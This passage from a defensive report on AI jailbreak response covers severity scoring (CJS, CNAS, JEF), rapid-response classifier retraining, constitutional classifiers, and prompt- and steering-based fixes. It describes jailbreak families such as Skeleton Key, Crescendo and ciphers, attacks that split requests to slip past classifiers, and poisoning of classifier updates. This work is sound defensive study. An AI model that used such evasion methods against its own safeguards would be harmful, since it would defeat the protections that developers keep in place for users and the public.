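- The jailbreak can be combined with other unfixed findings, and the combination is materially worse.

The floor applies to one assessment at a time. A later assessment can still be lower if the facts change, as Anthropic's main example shows, and it can also be higher. A technique that a trusted reporter is keeping secret gets no points for discoverability, but it could gain two overnight if someone posts it on a forum. It therefore makes sense for staff to work out the total for both cases at the start and prepare for the higher one.

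### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. Attackers could run their own code on a server by getting it to log a specially written piece of text. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding this flaw at different times, and 新智元 gives the resulting severity levels.

| Who uses the jailbreak, and when | Level |
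|---|---|
| An ordinary user, in December 2021 | CJS-4 |
| A security expert with elaborate prompts, in December 2021 | CJS-2 |
| Anyone, today | CJS-0 |

CJS rates how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. For both 2021 cases, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same model output adds no capability and scoring stops. CVSS instead rates the flaw itself. Log4Shell has had the maximum base score of 10 since 2021 because it is still just as damaging on an unpatched server.

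The difference between the two 2021 cases is harder to justify. 新智元 attributes it to the expert's existing knowledge. The need for elaborate prompts seems a better explanation, since it would lower the scores for ease of weaponization and perhaps discoverability. Either way, a final level of CJS-2 looks too low. The expert now knows of a critical, previously unknown flaw in software used all over the world, which is the first of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level. A developer that received such a report should warn Log4j's maintainers, whatever it decides about the jailbreak.

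### The CNAS axes

CNAS proposed a different set of four axes in late June 2026, a few days before Anthropic outlined its own. It wants two US government bodies to run the assessment: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency.

| CNAS axis | From least to most serious | Nearest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many prompts in one domain; many across several domains | Breadth, within cybersecurity only |
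| Depth | A single exchange; a longer conversation; a long task carried out by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | Minor or already available help; severe harm otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team; less skilled groups sharing methods; a published technique; a published prompt | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

CNAS assigns no points to its axes and gives no rule for combining them, so its proposal works better as a checklist than as a score. It does link severity to responses, which escalate from patching the jailbreak to wider safeguard changes and user identity checks, and then to cutting off public access. If a jailbreak gives many more people the ability to mount cyberattacks, CNAS also wants the government to help protect the likely targets, which would still be useful after the developer had done everything it could to the model.

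Depth, meaning how many steps a jailbreak keeps working for, is the most useful addition. A jailbreak that works for one answer may fail on a task with fifty steps, and serious cyberattacks tend to need many steps. Depth can change quickly. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Staff who rate a jailbreak as shallow should therefore test it again within a few days.

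Neither proposal has an axis for whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Yet Anthropic's example of the most severe class, to which it promises an immediate response, was a jailbreak that someone was using to devastate power grids or banks. Reviewers could raise a CJS level for active use, but requiring a log search during triage would be safer. Severity also depends on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on its own on a company's live systems. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in the second setting, and often only the company that deployed the model knows what it can reach.

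### Whether risk can rise unnoticed

A score that compares each jailbreak with existing tools can stay low while attackers become much more capable. Suppose five successive models each let an attacker work 20% faster than the best tool available at the model's release. Each jailbreak gets a low score for capability gain, but after the fifth, the attacker works about two and a half times as fast as at the start. The CNAS axis for unlocks has the same problem, because it gives a low rank to capabilities that are already available.

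Comparison with existing tools is still the right way to triage a single jailbreak. If a free tool gives the same help, blocking that help in one model stops almost nobody and causes false positives. The cumulative rise needs a separate measure with a fixed standard. Anthropic's compliance framework already has one for models. It distinguishes a model that gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of cyberattack (Tier 1) from one that can run a whole operation by itself and develop new methods (Tier 2). In September 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said it was getting closer to Tier 2. Developers could apply the same idea to jailbreaks by recording, next to the CJS level, what an attacker can now do in absolute terms.

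A rival's model can also lower a jailbreak's severity score. If two companies' models give the same dangerous help when jailbroken, each company could point to the other's model as an existing tool and score its own jailbreak at zero. Anthropic's draft includes publicly deployed resources in the comparison but doesn't settle whether a rival model counts if it has to be jailbroken too. It would be safer to count a rival model only if it gives the help without a jailbreak or if its weights are public, because otherwise its developer can still fix it.

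### Whether different people would give the same score

Neither Anthropic's draft nor CNAS's proposal includes a trial in which several people score the same jailbreaks independently. Scoring a jailbreak on CJS requires four judgements, each harder than deciding whether an attempt succeeded at all. Even on that simpler question, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *JADES* that existing methods were inconsistent and often disagreed with human judgement.

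The scale is most sensitive at the line between no capability gain and a little, which is also where a developer and a worried government are most likely to disagree. If two people score a public, broad, single-prompt jailbreak, and one gives it 0 for capability gain while the other gives it 1, the first stops at CJS-0 and the second reaches a total of 7 out of 10. A one-point disagreement on breadth changes the total by only one point.

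The best evidence of capability gain is a direct comparison. Staff can give the same task to weaker models, with the same tools and number of attempts, and have someone check the results without knowing which model produced them. Chu and colleagues' method might also help. They break a harmful question into smaller ones, score the answer to each, and combine the scores using weights. Scorers who did this for capability gain could at least see where they disagreed.

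### Who should do the scoring

A low score saves the developer from a costly emergency, and perhaps from a government order to withdraw the model. 新智元 accuses Anthropic of writing the rules and benefiting most from them. It also argues that the jailbreak behind the June dispute would have been CJS-0, so Fable 5 never needed to go offline. That is the outlet's own inference, but it explains why people outside Anthropic might distrust the scale even if its axes are sound.

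The floor stops managers from lowering a computed level, but not from choosing low scores on the axes. But the developer has information that others lack, such as the full logs and the details of its classifiers, so excluding it from scoring would make the result worse. Reporters may be biased toward high scores if a bug bounty pays more for severe findings. Governments can overreact when officials have little time or technical knowledge.

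Resilient Cyber proposes that an independent industry body own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, as the most natural choice. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, so this recommendation isn't disinterested either. Independent ownership would stop a company from rewriting the rules after a bad result, but someone would still have to apply them to each jailbreak, often within hours.

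The developer will probably produce the first score because it can start soonest, and an outsider can then check it. Anthropic did something like this informally in June, when it gave the security expert Katie Moussouris a copy of the White House's report on the jailbreak and asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026). For serious cases, it would be better to choose the outside reviewers in advance so that the developer can't pick a sympathetic one later. If the developer's and reviewers' scores differ by more than one level, the developer could contain the jailbreak as though the higher score were correct until they resolve the difference.

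### Why a cyber scale fits biology badly

Anthropic designed CJS for hacking, and at least three of its axes would need changes before anyone used it for biological weapons.

A jailbreak that helps novices make a known chemical or biological weapon could be catastrophic and still not get the top score for capability gain, which requires expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts. In biology, helping novices may be a greater worry than helping experts. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

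Ease of weaponization measures how much skill with language models an attacker needs to use a jailbreak. This works for hacking because a model can write the attack and, with the right tools, run it. Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so even a perfect single-prompt jailbreak leaves most of the work undone. CJS measures breadth in offensive cyber tasks, but for pathogens it would have to measure how many stages of the work the jailbreak covers.

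Testing is also harder in biology, because staff can run attack code against a copy of the target but can't safely make a pathogen to check a set of instructions. They have to rely on experts' opinions and indirect tests, which makes agreement between scorers less likely. And while software makers can patch a known flaw, people remain vulnerable to many known pathogens. Under CJS, a jailbreak that reveals widely published instructions would score zero in either field, but a developer should be slower to accept that score in biology, because a novice may need a clear explanation that fills small gaps in a published method.

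### Use since July 2026, and rival scales

Anthropic published the scale as an early draft and has since used it in public at least once, in its September safety document for Fable 5.1. There it said that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5, which leaves open how many medium or high ones its testers found. It gave no CJS levels for the eleven possible breaks that Trajectory Labs reported. By Anthropic's own reasoning they would presumably score zero, because all eleven used only requests that it permits and it expects weaker models to do as well unaided.

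OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8 by the summer. It covers more than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data, and focuses first on AI agents. Other schemes rate a model's defences instead of a particular jailbreak. MLCommons grades systems in five bands, with and without attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Estimates like these could make the CJS scores for effort less subjective.

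The closest rival for scoring single jailbreaks comes from 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula for its JEF score, which also runs from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT measures how well the technique transfers to other subjects, and FD measures how fully the answers supply the prohibited content. All four run from 0 to 1. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* lists subjects ranging from nerve agents and anthrax to reproducing Harry Potter, so the score covers more than hacking. A jailbreak that gets complete answers on every subject, but only from two of ten models and one of five companies, scores 6.8. It would score 10 if it worked on all ten models.

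A jailbreak that works on many companies' models gets a higher JEF score, but it could get a lower CJS level if those other models count as existing tools. A developer can use the CJS comparison with existing tools to decide how urgently to fix its own model, and the number of affected companies in JEF to decide how many others to warn.

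## Laboratory experiments: classifiers updated from a few examples

Once staff have confirmed a jailbreak and judged its urgency, the quickest lasting fix is usually to update a classifier, because this doesn't require changing the main model. For example, users might find that a chatbot answers blocked chemistry questions in a language that rarely appeared in the classifier's training data. Staff first collect examples from the report and the logs. A handful is too few to train on, so they have a language model write hundreds of variants that apply the same trick to other harmful requests. They then retrain the classifier on these variants and ordinary harmless requests. It is faster to add some of the examples to the classifier's instructions instead. Before deploying the new version, staff run it on harmless traffic to see what it blocks by mistake.

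Attackers change a jailbreak once it stops working, so a classifier update also has to stop versions that nobody has reported yet. Experiments can measure whether it does by updating the classifier on some versions of an attack and testing it on others.

### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the failure of static defences, some of which attackers had publicly broken within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and learn to block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. To test whether this was feasible, they built a benchmark from six known families of attack and prepared a variant of each that the defences would not see in advance.

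| Attack family | General idea | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model rewrites a prompt until it works | Distorted wording |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside another writing or coding task | A different kind of task |
| Skeleton Key | The user asks the model to change its rules on refusing | Extra pressure to comply |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | More examples |
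| Crescendo | The conversation approaches the request gradually | Encoded messages |
| Cipher | The request is in code | A different code |

The researchers used one set of 100 harmful requests to make the training attacks, a second set for the test attacks and a third for the variants, so a defence couldn't pass by memorising the requests. They protected three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, all long superseded. They placed Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier that read the user's request but not the answer, in front of each model. They assumed that a developer could recognise a harmful answer afterwards, but not in time to stop it.

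Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the examples:

- **Guard Fine-tuning** retrains the classifier on the observed attacks, generated variants and harmless requests.
- **Guard Few-shot** leaves the classifier's weights alone and shows it the five known attacks most similar to each incoming request.
- **Regex** blocks requests that match text patterns, which a language model has written to fit the known attacks.
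- **Embedding** converts each request into numbers that represent its meaning and trains a simple statistical classifier on them.
- **Defense Prompt** adds a reminder to the end of the user's request, in wording that a language model has adjusted until the known attacks fail.

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example from each family, it cut the success rate of further attacks from those families more than 240-fold, and of the unseen variants more than 15-fold. Regex also did well on familiar attacks, cutting their success rate more than 15-fold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants than fine-tuning did, because a text pattern catches particular wording, which an attacker can change.

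### How much the generated variants add

Peng and colleagues expanded the one example from each family by having a Llama model make 1,000 attempts at new attacks, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. The model first summarised the strategy behind the example and then applied it to a different harmful request. They trained the classifier on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

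Most of the benefit depended on these variants. When the researchers instead repeated the one observed example until the training set was the same size, attacks on the fine-tuned system succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the familiar and unseen kinds, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest reduced the attack success rate by roughly 40%, and the rate didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger. A team with only a few hours should therefore probably generate more variants before looking for a better model to write them.

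Many of the variants were also wrong. In one published example, the generator was supposed to produce a request for a bomb but instead produced a request for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. A classifier trained to treat this as an attack learns to block a harmless request. It makes sense to have a person or a second model check at least a sample of the variants before training.

### The cost in refusals, and the conditions

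All five methods increased refusals of harmless WildChat requests. Fine-tuning increased them least, and Peng and colleagues call the rise "minimal". It was small partly because they had set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. The harmless requests for training and testing also came from the same collection, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on, so some of the apparent precision came from adapting to WildChat. A developer whose customers are mostly chemists or security engineers couldn't assume that refusals of their harmless requests would increase as little.

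The paper doesn't claim that rapid response is enough in every case. For it to work, the developer has to discover the jailbreak before malicious users have done much with it. That is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use techniques similar to the attackers'. The developer also has to be able to test and release an update quickly.

Their remaining condition is that no single answer can cause a disaster, because a fix that arrives after the first success would then be too late. Rapid response suits cases where misuse takes many exchanges, or where attackers try a jailbreak on trivial requests before dangerous ones. The long biology projects that Anthropic worries about fit this description fairly well, but a jailbreak that exposes an unknown flaw in widely used software in one conversation does not.

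Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who understood the method might exploit it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Rapid Poison*. In their experiments, attackers who influenced about 1% of the training data could make the updated classifier block harmless requests of a chosen kind or miss harmful ones. Reports from outsiders therefore shouldn't go directly into training. The check on harmless traffic should also cover each subject and format separately, because a normal average block rate can hide one subject in which the classifier blocks nearly everything.

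### From the benchmark to a deployed model

Anthropic adopted the method for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At the time, Anthropic said it aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on the threat.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial of the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. The company split the prompts by date, generated variants from the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a more realistic test than the benchmark, because people wrote the attacks and had time to change their approach between the two halves. The result shows that the update would have stopped most of what they tried next against the old system. But none of them had faced the updated classifier,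 so the trial does not show how soon they would have found a way around it.

In the same trial, creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days. Faster training would therefore save little time. Anthropic's plan allowed 1 to 10 days for many classifier adjustments, and weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence.

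The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would correct much of this.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

The classifiers Anthropic was updating already had broad training from a different source. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a set of written rules listing harmful and harmless kinds of content. Their chemical-weapons example lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

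A language model trained without refusals generates requests in every category and answers them. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material, or wrap it in known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers also train on disguised versions. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless requests, collected from contractors instead of customers, and train two classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers.

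Staff can cover a new threat without waiting for real attacks by editing the rules and generating fresh data, provided someone can describe the forbidden content. This complements rapid response, where proliferation needs at least one example of the attack but no change to the rules. Rewriting rules can take longer than retraining on variants, as Anthropic found with Fable 5's biology classifier in 2026.

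The output classifier has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the text if the estimate passes a threshold. The training data only has labels for complete answers, so the researchers apply the final label at every point. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

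loss = λ × N + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the estimate of y after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. N, weighted by λ, is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it helps keep training stable.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers first set limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. They then picked the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Their early prototype, built for a trial with paid attackers, had prioritized robustness and refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site.

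The improved version had a longer list of harmless content, recalibrated thresholds, more varied training data and smaller classifiers. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Refusals on the chat site also rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, with a larger increase for questions about chemistry.

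### Cheap checks before costly ones

Each of the two classifiers saw only part of the conversation, which attackers exploited. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or disguise the answer so that it makes sense only alongside the question. These attacks often make the model less capable, but by widely varying amounts. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. A future attack might reduce the model's capability less.

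The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. They could use the existing input classifier for this without special training, but running it throughout the answer increased the safeguard's compute by half.

A cascade reduced the computing needed. As in Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, a lightweight first check decides what the more computationally demanding classifier reads. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so staff can make that stage very sensitive.

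In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the main model computes anyway. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier reads the exchange as well, and the system combines their scores:

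final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's output still counts toward the decision because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch attacks that either would miss alone.

A harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph. If training applies the answer's final label equally at every point, the probe learns to flag such openings even in harmless answers. The new training method instead gives most weight to the points where the probe's harm scores are highest, and it averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a block.

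| System | Compute for the safeguard (older system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last refusal figure comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system checked real traffic and recorded what it would have blocked. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

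In its own summary, Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model and that refusals fell by 87%. The 87% is the drop from the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the older design, the drop is about 32%, and the cascade without a probe refused less often than the final system. The saving in compute is therefore much better established than the size of the drop in refusals. Robustness doesn't seem to have declined, since paid attackers found serious vulnerabilities least often in the final system.

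In a cascade, staff can also try to contain an exploit by lowering the first classifier's threshold so that the second classifier checks more traffic. The main drawback is the extra computing time. Lowering the threshold helps only if the second classifier recognises the exploit.

### What a small false positive rate means at scale

These fractions of a percent matter when a service handles many requests. Suppose it receives 100 million a day, of which 1,000 use a new exploit. Staff can lower the existing classifier's threshold today or wait for a retrained classifier. Either would catch 99% of the exploit attempts, but the lowered threshold would wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate requests, or about 500,000 a day, while the retrained classifier would wrongly flag 0.05%, or about 50,000.

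| Each day | Retrained classifier | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit attempts blocked | 990 | 990 |
| Exploit attempts that get through | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 500,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that use the exploit | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The lowered threshold blocks about 450,000 more harmless requests a day. If retraining and release take five days, the total is about 2.25 million. A developer might reasonably accept this for a critical jailbreak, but for a minor one it would be better to leave the threshold alone and wait for the retrained classifier.

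Staff may be able to block fewer harmless requests by narrowing the emergency measure. If the exploit works only in very long requests, which make up 2% of traffic, they can lower the threshold for those alone. If false positives are spread evenly across traffic, that would block about 9,000 more harmless requests a day instead of 450,000. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model also reduces the effect on users, though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

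The table also shows that a block is poor evidence against a user. Even with the retrained classifier, about 98 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless, so suspending accounts after a single block would mostly punish people for harmless requests.

Small tests can miss important changes in a classifier's false positive rate. In a sample of 5,000 harmless requests, a rate of 0.05% produces an average of 2.5 false positives, and a rate of 0.1% produces five. Chance could easily hide that difference, which on this service amounts to 50,000 people's requests a day. Some developers accept a higher rate on purpose, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, but they still need a large enough sample to measure that rate.

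### Releasing an update without breaking the service

Developers spend some of the days between finishing a classifier and releasing it looking for such mistakes, so that they find them before customers do. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networking company Cisco does this for the guardrails it runs around customers' AI applications.

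Each night, Cisco's system collects new research papers and security reports and ranks them for its analysts:

priority = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the affected models, S is the credibility of the source, and E is how easy the attack is to carry out. The score ranges from 0 to 5. Analysts review reports that score above a threshold, and a language model drafts the first summary for them to correct.

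If the attack has recognisable wording, an analyst writes a signature, a text pattern like those used by antivirus software. Retraining a model and releasing it safely takes days to weeks, while a signature can go out quickly and its effect is easier to predict. In the Rapid Response experiment, text patterns worked well after a single example but poorly on variants, which supports using signatures first, as a stopgap until a classifier that generalises better is ready.

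Before releasing a signature, Cisco runs it against all the prompts in its database and examines what the new set of signatures catches that the old one didn't. A retrained model goes through more stages. Staff install it beside the current version and run both on a selected set of prompts. The analysts and the model's owners then review the differences and can use signatures to correct any systematic errors. Next, Cisco runs the new version in shadow mode and compares the two versions on the share of attacks they catch, the share of traffic they flag and their false positives before it begins moving customers to the new one. Staff never edit a version that is already in use, so they can return customers to exactly the system they had before if something goes wrong.

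All of these comparisons depend on knowing which prompts are harmless. Swanda and colleagues point out that labelling errors must be rarer than the false positives the company will accept. If the limit is 0.05%, fewer than one label in 2,000 can be wrong, so people still review the cases where the automatic labels are least certain.

The paper reports no response times for actual attacks and no counts of attacks stopped, so it is better evidence of how a careful release works than of how much protection it gives. Gradual release also leaves customers exposed to the exploit until they move to the new version, unless a signature covers them in the meantime.

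## Laboratory experiments: changing the instructions, the activations or the weights

A classifier can block a jailbreak without changing the model, but it may miss a well-disguised request, and someone who runs an open-weight model may not use a classifier at all. A developer can instead change how the model itself behaves by rewording its instructions, adjusting its activations while it runs, or altering its weights. These fixes get slower and harder to undo in roughly that order.

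Researchers need access to a model's internals to test most of these fixes, so nearly all the experiments used small open-weight models. The results are more useful for identifying which side effects to look for than for estimating how large they would be in Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Rewording the instructions

The fastest fix is to add a sentence to the system prompt. If users are hiding forbidden requests inside stories, staff can add a reminder that a fictional setting doesn't make a request acceptable. The change takes effect once the new prompt is live, and staff can undo it by deleting the sentence. xAI has repaired its chatbot Grok this way.

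Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested how well such additions work against new jailbreaks, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters each. One defence, a self-reminder, told the model to behave responsibly. Another showed it a fixed set of harmful requests with refusals. A third selected examples to suit each incoming request. The table gives average attack success rates for three jailbreaks that were treated as newly discovered.

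| Defence | Translation into another language | Skeleton Key | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 53.4% | 58.3% |
| Self-reminder | 4.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| Fixed examples | 1.7% | 40.8% | 20.3% |
| Matching examples | 0.0% | 20.4% | 9.7% |

The general defences did little against Skeleton Key, one of the attacks from the Rapid Response benchmark. Examples of a different attack didn't help either. With fixed examples built from ReNeLLM attacks, Skeleton Key still succeeded 42.5% of the time. Results also varied between models. The self-reminder cut ReNeLLM's success on Llama 3.1 from 39% to 4% but had no effect on Skeleton Key's success on Qwen, so a reminder that works on one model needs to be tested again on another.

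To supply matching examples, Chen and colleagues kept a database of 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. When a new jailbreak arrived, they added 100 examples of it, and the system placed the most similar stored examples in front of each user's request. This is close to the few-shot method in the Rapid Response experiment, except that the examples go to the main model rather than to a classifier. It takes more work than adding a new sentence but requires no training. With four examples per request, a standard test took 81 seconds instead of 49, and the system needed about twice the memory.

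Scores on coding, maths and general knowledge changed little. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where such a defence is most likely to go wrong. They also drew the test prompts from the same attacks as the examples, so the good results in the last row don't show how well the method works against variants of those attacks.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), a study by Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI, measured how a safety-minded system prompt affected refusals by Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. (The lead author is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.) Refusals of harmful requests rose from 58.3% to 69.5%, but refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 6.0% to 18.1%. On a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill"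 a computer process, refusals rose from 21.6% to 55.2%. The model's general knowledge hardly changed.

The study is less helpful on conversations that approach a harmful request gradually. Its figures for the attack success rate with a system prompt are unreliable, because it gives 29% in one place and 71% in another, and the researchers suspect problems with the AI judge.

### Steering: adding a push toward refusal

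Steering changes the model's activations during use and leaves the weights alone. The usual method starts from a simple comparison. Researchers run the model on prompts that it refuses and prompts that it answers, record the activations at the last token of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

r = average activation for refused prompts − average activation for answered prompts

The result, r, is a direction in the model's internal space that goes with refusing. While the model processes a new request, the system adds some of r to the activation h at one or more layers:

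h′ = h + λr

A larger λ pushes the model harder toward refusal, and setting λ to zero turns the fix off. Steering requires no retraining, so a prepared team could probably build a fix within a day.

But the push also affects harmless requests. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of limiting it, using seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

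| Steering | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless questions answered | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Same push on every request | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Older conditional method | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |

The older conditional method adds r only when a request's activations are similar enough to those of known harmful requests. It scored zero on maths with all three models in the study. Sheng and colleagues think its rule misclassified the maths problems as harmful requests. The failure may be due more to a badly placed threshold than to conditional steering itself, but a developer that tested only on ordinary conversation would have missed it.

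AlphaSteer has no on-off rule. It replaces the fixed push with Δh, where the matrix Δ makes the size of the push depend on the request:

Δh ≈ 0 for harmless requests, and Δh ≈ r for harmful ones

To find Δ, the researchers first identify the directions that harmless activations hardly use, known as their null space. They restrict Δ to those directions, so it barely changes the activations of a typical harmless request. They then fit Δ by regression so that harmful requests receive the full push. The restriction reliably protects only harmless requests that resemble the sampled prompts. A chemist's questions might use directions that everyday questions don't, and Δ could then push them too. The researchers haven't tested the method on large models or on models that reason at length.

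### What the Microsoft study found about general ability

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried a more targeted kind of steering, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a "feature", and many features seem to correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour. If one feature controls refusal, staff could turn it up without disturbing the rest.

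The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on one layer of Phi-3 Mini. They recorded which features were active while the model refused a request for instructions for a petrol bomb, and tested 52 candidates on 250 other prompts. For the best one, they then fixed its value at c:

1. Encode the activation x as a list of features z.
2. Set the chosen feature zᵢ to c and leave the others alone.
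3. Decode the list back into an activation and pass it to the next layer.

They tried this both on every request and only on requests that a separate classifier flagged as harmful.

| Steering, with c = 12 | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| On every request | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
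| On flagged requests | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

The loss of knowledge surprised the researchers, because the model never refused a question in those tests. It answered badly, and picked C far too often on multiple-choice questions. Turning up an unrelated philosophy feature also did great damage, so the cause seems to be this way of steering, not refusal itself.

Conditional steering avoided most of the damage. This result may overstate the benefit, because the classifier came from the makers of the benchmark that supplied the harmful and harmless requests. If the classifier misses a jailbreak, the steering does not switch on.

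How strong the push must be depends on the attack. Some attacks append a string of characters that a program has optimised against the model. Setting two refusal features to 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.8% to 13.0%, with only a small loss of general knowledge. Against an attacker that keeps rewriting its prompt, setting one feature to 4 cut the success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%, and the researchers had to raise the setting to 12 to bring the rate down to 10%. A developer that already knows the exploit can therefore test whether a low setting is enough before accepting the drawbacks of a high one.

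### Steering experiments since then

Better feature selection has reduced some of these drawbacks. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the model's activations on the same harmful words with and without a jailbreak around them. They then steered the features that shifted consistently, often tens or hundreds at once. They used five kinds of attack to choose the features and held back seven others for testing, including six that rewrite the request completely.

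On all four models, this balanced safety and usefulness better on the unseen attacks than the strongest method without an autoencoder did. General knowledge stayed almost unchanged even when safety improved greatly, unlike in the Microsoft result, but instruction-following still fell roughly in proportion to the safety gains. The adjustment reduces to one fixed vector, so the model can run without an autoencoder once deployed.

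Steering may also help with prompt injection. In *CounterSteer* (2026), attackers that adapted to the defence succeeded about a quarter as often as they did against an undefended agent, while every prompt-based defence failed. Attackers could still manipulate the details of an action, such as the account number in a payment the user had requested.

Steering a model for purposes unrelated to safety can still make it less safe. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested steering meant to make models refuse fewer harmless requests or format their answers as structured data, and both kinds made jailbreaks more likely to succeed. A developer should rerun its jailbreak tests after any such change. It should also check its probes and other activation classifiers, because steering changes the activations they use as input.

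### Small patches and edits

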